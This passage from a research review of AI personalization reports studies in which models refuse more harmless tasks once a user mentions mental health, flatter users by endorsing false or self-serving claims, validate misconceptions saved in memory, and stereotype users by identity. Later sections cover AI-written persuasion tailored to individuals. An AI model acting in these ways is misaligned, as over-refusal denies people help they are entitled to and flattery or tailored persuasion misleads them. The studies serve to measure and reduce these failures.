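The reported diagnoses are an imperfect standard. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of clinical encounters lead to a diagnostic error, and participants may have misremembered or misreported what their doctor told them. Such mistakes would lower the scores of all five chatbots and make it harder to tell them apart, so they are unlikely to have caused the gap.

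But participants saw the chatbot's list before they reported a diagnosis, and some saw it before they saw a doctor. A patient who arrives saying "I think it's a urinary infection" may influence the doctor's diagnosis. A list of five named conditions is easier to pass on than a general discussion of fatigue, so this influence could have slightly favoured the interviewing chatbots.

The study also compared the chatbots with doctors. Clinicians read the transcripts, with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, and wrote their own lists. Another clinician then ranked the three lists for each case without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's list ranked first in 53.3% of cases, compared with the third expected by chance (Breda and Sunshine, 2026, *SymptomAI*, a post on Google's research blog). It was also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model could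 interpret the answers it had, but weaker evidence about interviewing, because the doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, but when Breda and colleagues gave the transcripts to later Gemini models, the diagnoses improved consistently but only slightly. The information users gave may have limited accuracy more than the model's reasoning did, although errors in the reported diagnoses would also limit any model's score. The test couldn't show how a newer model would have run the interview. If newer models ask better questions without special instructions, a repeat of the experiment would find a smaller gain, because the user-led chatbot would do better.

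A questionnaire may work about as well as a conversation. Breda and colleagues gave 1,509 people from a general survey panel a fixed set of questions about a recent illness and had the model diagnose them from their answers. Its top-5 accuracy was between 75% and 80% for both this group and the Fitbit users, even though the questionnaires averaged 422 words and the conversations 748. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the panel members already had their diagnosis and had to imagine that they hadn't yet seen the doctor, so they may have remembered the details that turned out to matter.

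Asking questions also doesn't make the model equally accurate for all users. In the same survey, it was more accurate for people with more education and for those who felt confident in understanding medical information. Someone who has trouble describing a pain will also have trouble answering questions about it.

Google also tested AMIE, its conversational medical AI, by having it interview patients at a primary care clinic (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, which the researchers took from patients' charts eight weeks later. This is a better standard than asking patients what the doctor said. Independent raters found AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as those of the clinic's doctors, but the doctors' plans were more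 practical and cost-effective. The trial didn't include a version of AMIE that asked fewer questions, so it can't show how much of AMIE's accuracy came from asking.

### What users thought of the questions

People may appreciate an assistant's questions whether or not the questions lead to a better answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google with 163 people, who brought their own health questions. The researchers developed Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that tries to find out more about the user's situation.

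In the first of four studies, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. One man said it was more like talking to a doctor, and that he felt a little more confident because it asked for more information first. His confidence came from being asked questions, before he could have known whether the answer was any good. A chatbot that asked the same questions but ignored his replies might have reassured him just as much.

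Users don't always notice that an assistant is asking them something. In the second study, the chatbot put its questions at the end or in the middle of long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One participant took them for rhetorical questions to think about. The researchers then tried putting the questions in the main column of the screen and the current answer beside them. Google Research's *Towards better health conversations* describes a final version that asks up to three questions at a time and also gives its best current answer, so users can get something useful even if they decline to say more.

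In the last and largest study, 130 people used both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of the conversations people shared, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini, which asked no question at all in 90%. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged about five turns with Wayfinding AI and just over three with ordinary Gemini.

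When participants compared the two chatbots directly, they found Wayfinding AI more helpful, better at understanding their goals and more tailored to their situation. They also found its questions more relevant, as expected given that the other chatbot seldom asked any. But they had no clear preference about which was more efficient, which did more to help them achieve their goal or which they would use next time. If the questions had led to much better answers, participants should have preferred Wayfinding AI on some of those last three measures, although people without medical training may not recognize a better answer.

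The study by Sayres and colleagues is evidence about satisfaction and about how tailored an answer seems. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and the researchers told participants not to act on them. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, so the higher ratings may not be due to the questions alone.

SymptomAI tested two chatbots that chose their own questions, and found that one of them, a variant of Wayfinding AI, gave more accurate diagnoses than the user-led chatbot. The finding that people liked a chatbot of this kind comes from a different experiment, so the conversations they liked best may not have been the most accurate.

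Asking questions can also make answers worse. Sayres and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply telling a model to ask clarifying questions made it perform worse, and other work in which models did worse when they received the facts over several turns than all at once. An interview gives the model more information but also a longer and messier text to reason about. SymptomAI's gain shows that the benefit of the added information can outweigh the harm from the longer text, at least in a well-organized interview about symptoms.

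### Money, health and vulnerable users

There is much less evidence about other kinds of advice. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about personal finance as well as health. They added personal facts to the user's question instead of having the models ask for them, so the experiment tests whether having the facts helps.

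People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, heavy debts, a chronic illness or no one to help them. Another model then scored how safe each answer would be to follow, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The score was based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

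The researchers first asked questions that contained no personal facts, and had the judge score each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a specific client. The answers scored about 5 for a generic user, which counts as safe. When the judge knew that the user was one of the highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed about the same or rose. A generic answer can therefore seem safe to someone who doesn't know who will follow it, as the ibuprofen advice for back pain did.

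In the second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts to the question, such as "I make about $35,000 a year". With more facts, safety scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. That gain was statistically significant but modest, and the answers still scored about a point lower than when the judge didn't know the client. Scores for the other clients changed little.

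The remaining gap may exist because the models lacked the facts that mattered, since they saw at most five of the 14 entries in each client's profile. If so, more questions would help. But the models may have had the important facts and given much the same advice anyway, in which case more questions would collect more data without improving the advice. Testing the models with all 14 entries in the question would help distinguish between these explanations.

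Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether it matters which facts users give. For each topic, ten professionals ranked the facts by how much they matter for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. Adding facts in either order worked about equally well. This is weak evidence that users already volunteer what is important and that an assistant needn't ask, because the two lists of five facts were nearly the same. They shared an average of 4.5 facts on health topics and 3.75 on financial ones, so the comparison had little chance of finding a difference. The users were also only predicting what they would disclose, and Bean's participants left out some relevant facts even though they had them available.

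The scores need some caution because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the model judge's ratings against those of human experts. A model judge may credit an answer for mentioning the user's debt even if the advice is no different. The scores also measure only safety, which is one part of accuracy. Telling everyone to leave their money in a savings account and consult a professional might score well, but it would be poor advice for someone with a secure income who wants to retire early. The finding that generic advice suits vulnerable people worse is more trustworthy than the exact scores, because its direction was consistent across all three models and both subjects.

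### The facts that helped

The evidence that asking questions improves accuracy is strongest for questions about the problem itself. SymptomAI's standard interview was mostly about the symptoms, and at least some of the 27-point gain probably came from the answers, even after allowing for list length and dropouts. But no experiment here measured how much each question contributed, so the questions about timing may account for most of the gain and the one about daily life for none of it.

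Facts about a person's circumstances, such as income, debts and other illnesses, also seem to help, though the measured effect is smaller and relies on a model's assessment. They matter most for people whose circumstances differ from what a generic answer assumes. As with blood thinners, an average over all users will therefore understate how much asking about them helps the people who need it.

In medicine, facts about who someone is, such as their sex and age, can also be facts about the problem. In the conversation about the urinary infection, the chatbot's fourth suggestion was an ovarian cyst, "if you are female". The user hadn't mentioned their sex, and asking would have either ruled out that possibility or kept it open. The user's sex wouldn't help answer a question about which savings account pays the most interest. Kempermann and colleagues added demographic and financial facts together,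 so their results can't show whether the purely demographic ones improved anything.

None of these experiments tested whether facts about character make advice more correct. The chatbots in SymptomAI were not designed to find out whether users were anxious, conscientious or conservative, and knowing this probably wouldn't have helped them recognize gallstones. Google DeepMind's relationship-advice experiment collected such facts but had no outside assessment of the advice. Character could still matter when the right choice depends on what a person can tolerate. For example, an investor who knows that they panic and sell whenever prices fall may do better with a safer portfolio than one chosen from their income and age alone. A study could test this by checking the recommended portfolio against goals the investor had stated beforehand. A higher rating from the investor wouldn't be enough to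 show that the advice was better, because people in the Wayfinding study liked being asked questions before they had heard the answer.

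## How personal context can make answers worse

Having extra information can't hurt a perfectly rational decision maker, but it can make a language model's answers worse because models are less reliable at ignoring what is irrelevant. The model receives a user's profile in the same text as the question, and any fact in the profile can affect the answer, including facts that should make no difference.

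### Details that don't matter

A retired police officer, widowed and diabetic, asked what GDP measures and how it differs from GNP. Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly, then added that, given his background, he might appreciate that economists use GDP to judge a country's health much as people use crime statistics to judge how safe a city is.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models user profiles that list ten facts such as age, job, health and emotional state. Their test, PRISK, also supplies memories of earlier conversations that are related to the question but don't help answer it. For example, when asked about the causes of the French Revolution, the model is also told that the user has been to Paris and enjoyed the food.

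These details usually clutter an answer without making it wrong. An anxious student who asked what a balance sheet shows got a correct explanation, followed by advice to consider her college's counselling services. On standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%.

PRISK has three measures, each scored from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages for the 13 models, and how useful people found the answers, rated from 1 to 5.

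| What PRISK measures | What a score of 100 means | Score with no personal context | Score with profile and memory | Usefulness rating without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant details | The answer brings in no personal details it doesn't need | 99.9 | 54.0 | 3.1 and 3.6 |
| Useful options | The answer includes every option that would be useful to this person | 81.3 | 39.6 | 4.6 and 4.3 |
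| Balance | The answer is as balanced as one written for nobody in particular | 86.9 | 25.3 | 3.9 and 3.8 |

Wang and colleagues report drops of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, but these are points on the scale, not shares of answers that went wrong. For irrelevant details, another model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 54 corresponds to a grade of about 3.2. A grade of 3 means the answer adapts to the person in ways whose relevance is debatable. The average also covers models with very different scores. With a profile and memory, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

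The usefulness ratings barely changed, and they rose for irrelevant details. A company that relied on its users' ratings could conclude that mentioning the police career improved the answers.

### Treating identity as evidence

Wang and colleagues also compared the answers different people got when they asked about common kinds of side income. The answers steered people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts. People in poor physical health were less likely to be told about consulting. Health may affect which side jobs suit a person, but poor health could just as well be a reason to suggest consulting, which people can do sitting down. This analysis covered one question and compared 42 options across several personal attributes, so a few of the differences are probably due to chance.

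A user's identity can also affect whether an assistant helps at all. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as search, on harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. One group of agents saw only the task. A second group first saw a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. A third saw the same biography with the sentence "I have a mental health condition" added.

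Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% with the extra sentence. Two other Claude models showed smaller rises. More than half of the rise for Opus came from the biography alone, which revealed nothing more sensitive than a liking for films. Across models, the extra sentence had a modest effect that was not consistently significant once Yildirim corrected for the number of comparisons. Opus probably refused so many harmless tasks even with no biography because they were modelled on malicious ones, so refusals of everyday requests should be rarer.

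Most models also refused more of the harmful tasks, so they may have become more cautious in general. The cause could be stigma, a safety filter triggered by the words "mental health", or the model treating the user as vulnerable. In a small follow-up, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. People who mention their mental health to get better answers may therefore get less help.

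### Fewer options

An accurate memory of a user's past preference can still make advice worse if the user's needs have changed. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant that relies on such a memory and recommends fast tracks that clash with what the user currently needs.

To measure narrowing, Wang and colleagues collected all the options that a model suggested to 50 people, marked which ones would be useful to each person, and counted how many of the useful options each answer included. On average, answers included 81.3% of them without personal context and 39.6% with a profile and memory. In one extreme case, a teenage musician got a list only 13% as long as the one produced without personal context.

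This drop is the easiest of the three to defend, because someone who asks a friend for ideas usually wants a few good ones rather than twenty. The researchers told the grading model to count an option as useful unless it was clearly impractical, harmful or irrelevant, so a short list of the best options would score badly. PRISK doesn't rank the options, so it can't show whether the missing ones were the worst or the best. The pattern in the side-income answers is more worrying than the average, because it suggests stereotypes influenced what the models left out.

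### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is hard to define because users are often right, and an assistant should agree with them when they are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

PRISK tested whether users' stated preferences slant answers on matters of opinion. An evaluation of a philosopher, for example, shouldn't depend on who is asking. But when a user whose profile said that German idealist philosophy was deliberately obscure asked for an evaluation of Hegel, GPT-5.4 referred to that preference and wrote that "Hegel often seems to turn insight into fog". When the researchers reversed users' stated preferences, the slant of 94.8% of the answers reversed too.

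PRISK's exact balance scores are less reliable than this reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49 without personal context, when it had no user preference to follow, so the grading model's scores probably reflected something besides sycophancy.

One likely reason AI models agree with users is that they are trained on people's approval. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model to write more answers like the ones people chose. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. A user's profile then gives it more to agree with, including beliefs the user hasn't mentioned in the conversation.

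Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three collections of such judgments. In one from Anthropic, the answer people chose was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. People were often rewarding agreement with a user who was right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Training a model on people's approval can therefore make it flatter users, but how much depends on which people the developer asks and on the topic.

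Developers also use AI models as judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small Llama models trained to satisfy instructions of this kind agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to produce one. When they picked values at random, some of the differences were in the opposite direction.

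Training a model to sound friendly had a much larger effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary of the study (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). For example, most models will say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack. A warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's web page for the project (2026).

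This experiment changed the models' tone, not the information they had about their users. It is still relevant to assistants that ask personal questions, because warmth worsened answers most when users expressed vulnerability, and asking people about their worries invites them to express it.

### Two weeks of real conversations

For about two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI model, sending an average of 90 messages each. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used these conversations to test whether five models would tell a user that they had behaved badly.

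The researchers adapted the test's ten scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. In one, a person asks whether they were wrong not to react more enthusiastically to something. Readers had blamed the person asking in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. A student's chats about homework or recipes couldn't change who was at fault in somebody else's quarrel, so a model that used personal context well would have given the same verdict with or without it.

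Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile (a model's summary of the student, drawn from that conversation).

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
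| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, the share of answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user rose from 30% to roughly 75%. Jain and colleagues write this rise, the largest, as "+45%", but it is in percentage points because it comes from a regression on a yes-or-no outcome. A relative rise of 45% would have brought the share to only about 44%.

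The profile contained no information about the student that wasn't already in the conversation, so knowing more about the user can't explain why the profile had a much larger effect on three models. One difference is that the profile came inside a prompt telling the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts. A company could remove such an instruction without deleting any information about its users.

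Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the user. The researchers strung together unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations about factual questions and writing tasks. Sycophantic answers rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of the 12-point rise that Gemini showed with real conversations may therefore have had little to do with the user. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. The Llama figure is less reliable than the others because the model produced gibberish with over half of the unrelated conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

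Political slant followed a different pattern. Students rated how closely explanations of issues such as immigration and taxes matched their own views, and giving models their conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could predict a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views on a four-point scale than when it couldn't predict them at all. Unlike excusing someone's behaviour, slanting an explanation towards their politics requires information about them.

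The main weakness of the advice test is that the user was at fault in every scenario, so the test would not have shown whether a model had become harsher towards blameless people.

### The right profile and the wrong one

Giving a model a profile might make it agree with the user more because of the details about that user, or simply because the profile describes somebody. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models with 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. The models saw that person's profile, someone else's profile or no profile.

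Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, while somebody else's profile hardly changed it. The increase with the user's own profile appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was the same for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones.

Some of this rise may have been reasonable. If a user says their novel is ready for publishers, a profile listing three published novels makes the claim more believable. The researchers decided in advance how well-founded each claim was and kept that label whatever information the model was given, so a reasonable increase in agreement could count as sycophancy.

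The experiment also gave the models long conversations, of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A conversation with one of the invented people raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even if it was the wrong person. A conversation of maths, science and coding questions lowered it by 1.5 points. This complicates Jain's suggestion about length, because both experiments added long text that revealed nothing about the user, yet agreement rose in several models in Jain's experiment and fell slightly on average in this one. The two experiments used mostly different models, but the kind of conversation may matter too, since technical questions with definite answers could make a model more critical.

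The profile had less effect when it was further from the message. With the technical conversation between them, it added 3.9 points instead of 7. Assistants that insert a summary of the user just before each question may therefore be putting it in the worst place.

### Advice and debate

Personal context can also make a model more willing to challenge the user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on five sets of questions. They attached randomly chosen personas describing an invented user's age, income, personality and intelligence, without telling the models how to use them. Another model then compared an answer written with a persona to one written without. If personas made no difference, each kind of answer would win half the comparisons.

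On requests for personal advice, the answer with a persona was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more tentative in 70%. The increase in validation was statistically significant in six of the nine models. But the answer with a persona was more accepting of the user's framing in only 27% of comparisons. For example, one question asked how to avoid regretting large purchases. An assistant might accept that framing and suggest a waiting period, or it might ask why the person keeps making them.

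Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence and note that models often based the challenge on the user's traits. But the personas were random, and nobody checked whether the challenges were right. A model that is given "low conscientiousness" and answers that the real problem is the user's impulsiveness may be treating identity as evidence again.

In debates, personas seemed to make models give way. When the user strongly disagreed, the judge rated the answer with a persona as more open and less confident in 73% of comparisons. But the judge looked for signs such as "might", "perhaps" and questions to the user, so a model could score as more open just by being more polite. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model, Qwen3 235B, and recorded when it switched sides. Knowing the opponent's persona didn't significantly increase switching. The model switched more often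 only when the opponent also filled their arguments with personal experiences and feelings. Because this changed the arguments too, the result reflects what users say at least as much as what the assistant knows.

On factual questions, personas made almost no difference. The models answered multiple-choice questions in philosophy and law after the user had insisted on a wrong answer, and this insistence caused nearly all the loss in accuracy. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law without a persona, and by 15 and 16 points with one.

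### Why the results differ

Jain's team tested models on Reddit posts whose writers were at fault, and found that memory profiles made several models much more likely to excuse the user. Kelley and Riedl also used such posts, but found that personas had no systematic effect on how much responsibility the models assigned.

The instructions given to the model seem a likelier explanation for the different results than the use of real users. Jain's profiles came from students and Kelley and Riedl's personas were invented, but PRISK found a similar rise to Jain's without recruiting any users. In PRISK, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kelley and Riedl also tested, sided with people who were clearly at fault 67.5% of the time, and adding a profile raised that by 19.5 points. Jain's team and Wang and colleagues both put the profile in what they call a personalization prompt, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave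 no instructions about the persona. However, none of these experiments varied the instruction while keeping the profile the same.

Results also depend on what the judge is asked. Jain's judge assessed whether an answer suggested any wrongdoing at all, while Kelley and Riedl's assessed which of two answers assigned more responsibility. Judges' results differ even more clearly for Anthropic's models. When given a profile, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.2 out of 100 for balance in PRISK, among the worst results. Yet Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe some Claude models as close to the lowest possible rate of inappropriate agreement when tested on ill-founded claims. Both results can be correct, because a model can dwell on Hegel's obscurity for a reader who dislikes him and still refuse to endorse a false statement about him.

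Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast between advice and debate to the assistant's role. They think a model giving advice uses personal details to diagnose the problem, while a model talking to a peer uses them to get along. This is plausible, but they measured acceptance of the user's framing in one setting and openness in the other. The role also can't be the whole explanation, because agreement rose in Jain's scenarios, which were requests for advice too.

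Models seem somewhat protected when a question has a correct answer, because a persona's age or personality gives them no reason to choose option B over option C in a law question. They lose this protection if the personal context itself contains a wrong answer.

### Wrong beliefs in memory

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested three models on factual questions preceded by a memory of the user's mistaken belief. Accuracy fell in all three, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went along with the mistake 52.3% of the time, up from 24.3% without the memory.

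Ordinary conversations can put such beliefs into memory. Suppose a user says they always take ibuprofen with Eliquis, a blood thinner, and that it's perfectly safe. The assistant warns them about bleeding. A memory system that extracts facts about the user may save "takes ibuprofen safely with Eliquis" and omit the warning. Months later, the user asks what to take for back pain, and the assistant retrieves its own record that the combination is safe.

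*Recalling Too Well* (2026), from the business AI company Writer, reproduces this process with synthetic conversations in which a user states a misconception. Memory systems increased sycophancy in every family of models tested, mainly because of how they extract memories. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) reports that on moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was sycophantic 1.6% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, but 40.2% of the time when it got memories extracted by Mem0, a commercial system. This is an extreme case, but every model's rate at least tripled with at least one of the three memory systems.

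When the researchers replaced the extracted memories with the raw conversation in the same format, sycophancy fell by about half. The extracted memories had left out the assistant's objections and any doubts the user developed. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation too reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. A plain written summary, about as long as the extracted memories, worked even better.

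Users may have trouble noticing these errors. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), Writer's researchers tested models on financial questions that could be answered from company filings. They added a realistic note that described the analyst using the system and contradicted the correct answer. The note reduced accuracy more when it was in the prompt than when it came through a tool, as it would from a memory system. But when it came through a tool, the models seldom mentioned the conflict, according to Writer, so an analyst could get a wrong figure with no sign that the note and the filing disagreed.

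## Whether personal details make arguments more persuasive

A personal detail that doesn't make an answer more accurate may still make people more willing to believe it. Psychologists expected this before chatbots existed. A message that fits someone's personality, motives or identity can seem more relevant to them and lead them to relate it to their own life, according to earlier research reviewed in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. Tailoring messages was laborious because somebody had to write a separate version for each kind of reader. A language model can write one for every reader in seconds, so researchers began testing whether tailored messages persuade people better than one good message for everybody.

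### The experiments that raised the concern

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. They had GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT write adverts and political appeals for people with particular personalities, motives or moral values. In one study, participants compared an iPhone advert written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and then took a personality test. The more extraverted they were, the more effective they found the extraverts' advert. Telling people that an AI had written the adverts to suit different personalities made no detectable difference. Of the 33 effects Matz and colleagues tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024)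 also found that people rated political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality.

Most of Matz's tests compared a matching message with a mismatched one, so they can't show whether the match attracted people or the mismatch put them off. The last study compared personalized adverts with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote each of 297 people an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on a personality test they had taken months earlier. The Rome advert for disorganized people included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" People who saw a personalized Rome advert first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic one first. When everyone had rated both versions, the difference was $58. Personalization made no significant difference for the sneakers.

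The generic Rome advert may have been a weak comparison. ChatGPT's only instruction for it was to write a short advert, and the example Matz and colleagues print has about 70 words, while their three personalized examples have 90 to about 120. If the other adverts followed the same pattern, part of the $117 may have come from the personalized adverts describing more of Rome.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people with either another person or GPT-4 for live debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates, the opponent, whether human or GPT-4, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

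In the best-known result, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had no personal information, so both the debater and the information differed. The figure is a change in odds, not the share of people who changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues translate it as personalized GPT-4 being the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

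Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details isolates their effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but they had made a calculation error. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that the personal details raised the odds by 48.7% (95% confidence interval from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise, p = 0.07). Each of the two groups had only 150 people, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit or no benefit. Human debaters who received the same details did no better than those who didn't.

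### Tailored, untailored and wrongly tailored messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger experiment, with 8,587 people in the United States. A tenth of them read nothing, and the rest each read one message of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote to promote a position on one of four issues.

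The generic message in this study was a strong baseline, because the researchers told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion and choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. For targeted messages, GPT-4 also received one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation, religion and party. A third group got false personalization, meaning messages tailored to a profile that wasn't theirs. The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for the position, in percentage points, compared with reading no message.

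| Issue | Untargeted | Targeted at the reader | Targeted at a wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, targeted messages were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. Untargeted messages did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. On China and NATO, targeting made the messages significantly less persuasive. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader didn't clearly make its messages more persuasive either.

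In the NATO results, messages targeted at the reader did 4.7 points better than messages targeted at a wrong profile, but 2.8 points worse than messages written for nobody in particular. Whether personalization appears to help therefore depends on the comparison. A study with only matched and mismatched messages, like most of those by Matz and colleagues, would have found the 4.7-point advantage but not that untargeted messages did better.

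Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. Another explanation they offer is that GPT-4 may not accurately predict what people with a given set of attributes believe, and so may write for a stereotype. They don't rule out that personalization could work, and they repeat in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that a more powerful model or a different method might do better.

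*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for other topics. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total, GPT-4 tried to change people's minds about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. It used a generic message, a targeted message or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. Each moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither targeting nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they may have missed a smaller benefit.

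Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the main argument each participant received. The full texts differed across approaches, but the summaries were much the same, so GPT-4 was giving people similar reasons in different words. The study is therefore a fairly direct test of whether personalized wording persuades.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, that tested persuasion with real money. Each person read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to a contrasting profile.

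In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones, but false personalization reduced donations. In the second, a personalized post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalized one.

Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts in the second experiment, so the AI can't have become better at personalizing. They replaced only the human-written posts, this time recruiting ordinary Americans to write for people like themselves. These writers may have personalized their posts better, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the gain from personalization depended on who wrote the posts. Readers' ratings suggest that GPT-4.5's personalization added nothing. In the second experiment, its generic posts scored 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its personalized posts 4.93, and its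 falsely personalized posts 4.55.

These gains and losses are tiny, since 2.6% of 10 cents is about a quarter of a cent. The charities were also competing for the same bonus, so the experiments show which appeals people favoured when they saw all six together, but not whether a personalized appeal makes people give more in total.

### What adds more than personal details

Hackenburg and Margetts thought personalization might help more in a conversation than in a single message, which gives a model only one chance to use personal details. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. A chatbot tried to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with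 the position on a 100-point scale before and after.

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing. The simplest was to give the chatbot the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The second was to train the chatbot on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine more facts, such as age, gender and party. The third used a reward model, a second model that scored a dozen or more possible replies by how much each was likely to shift that participant's opinion. The chatbot then sent the reply with the highest score.

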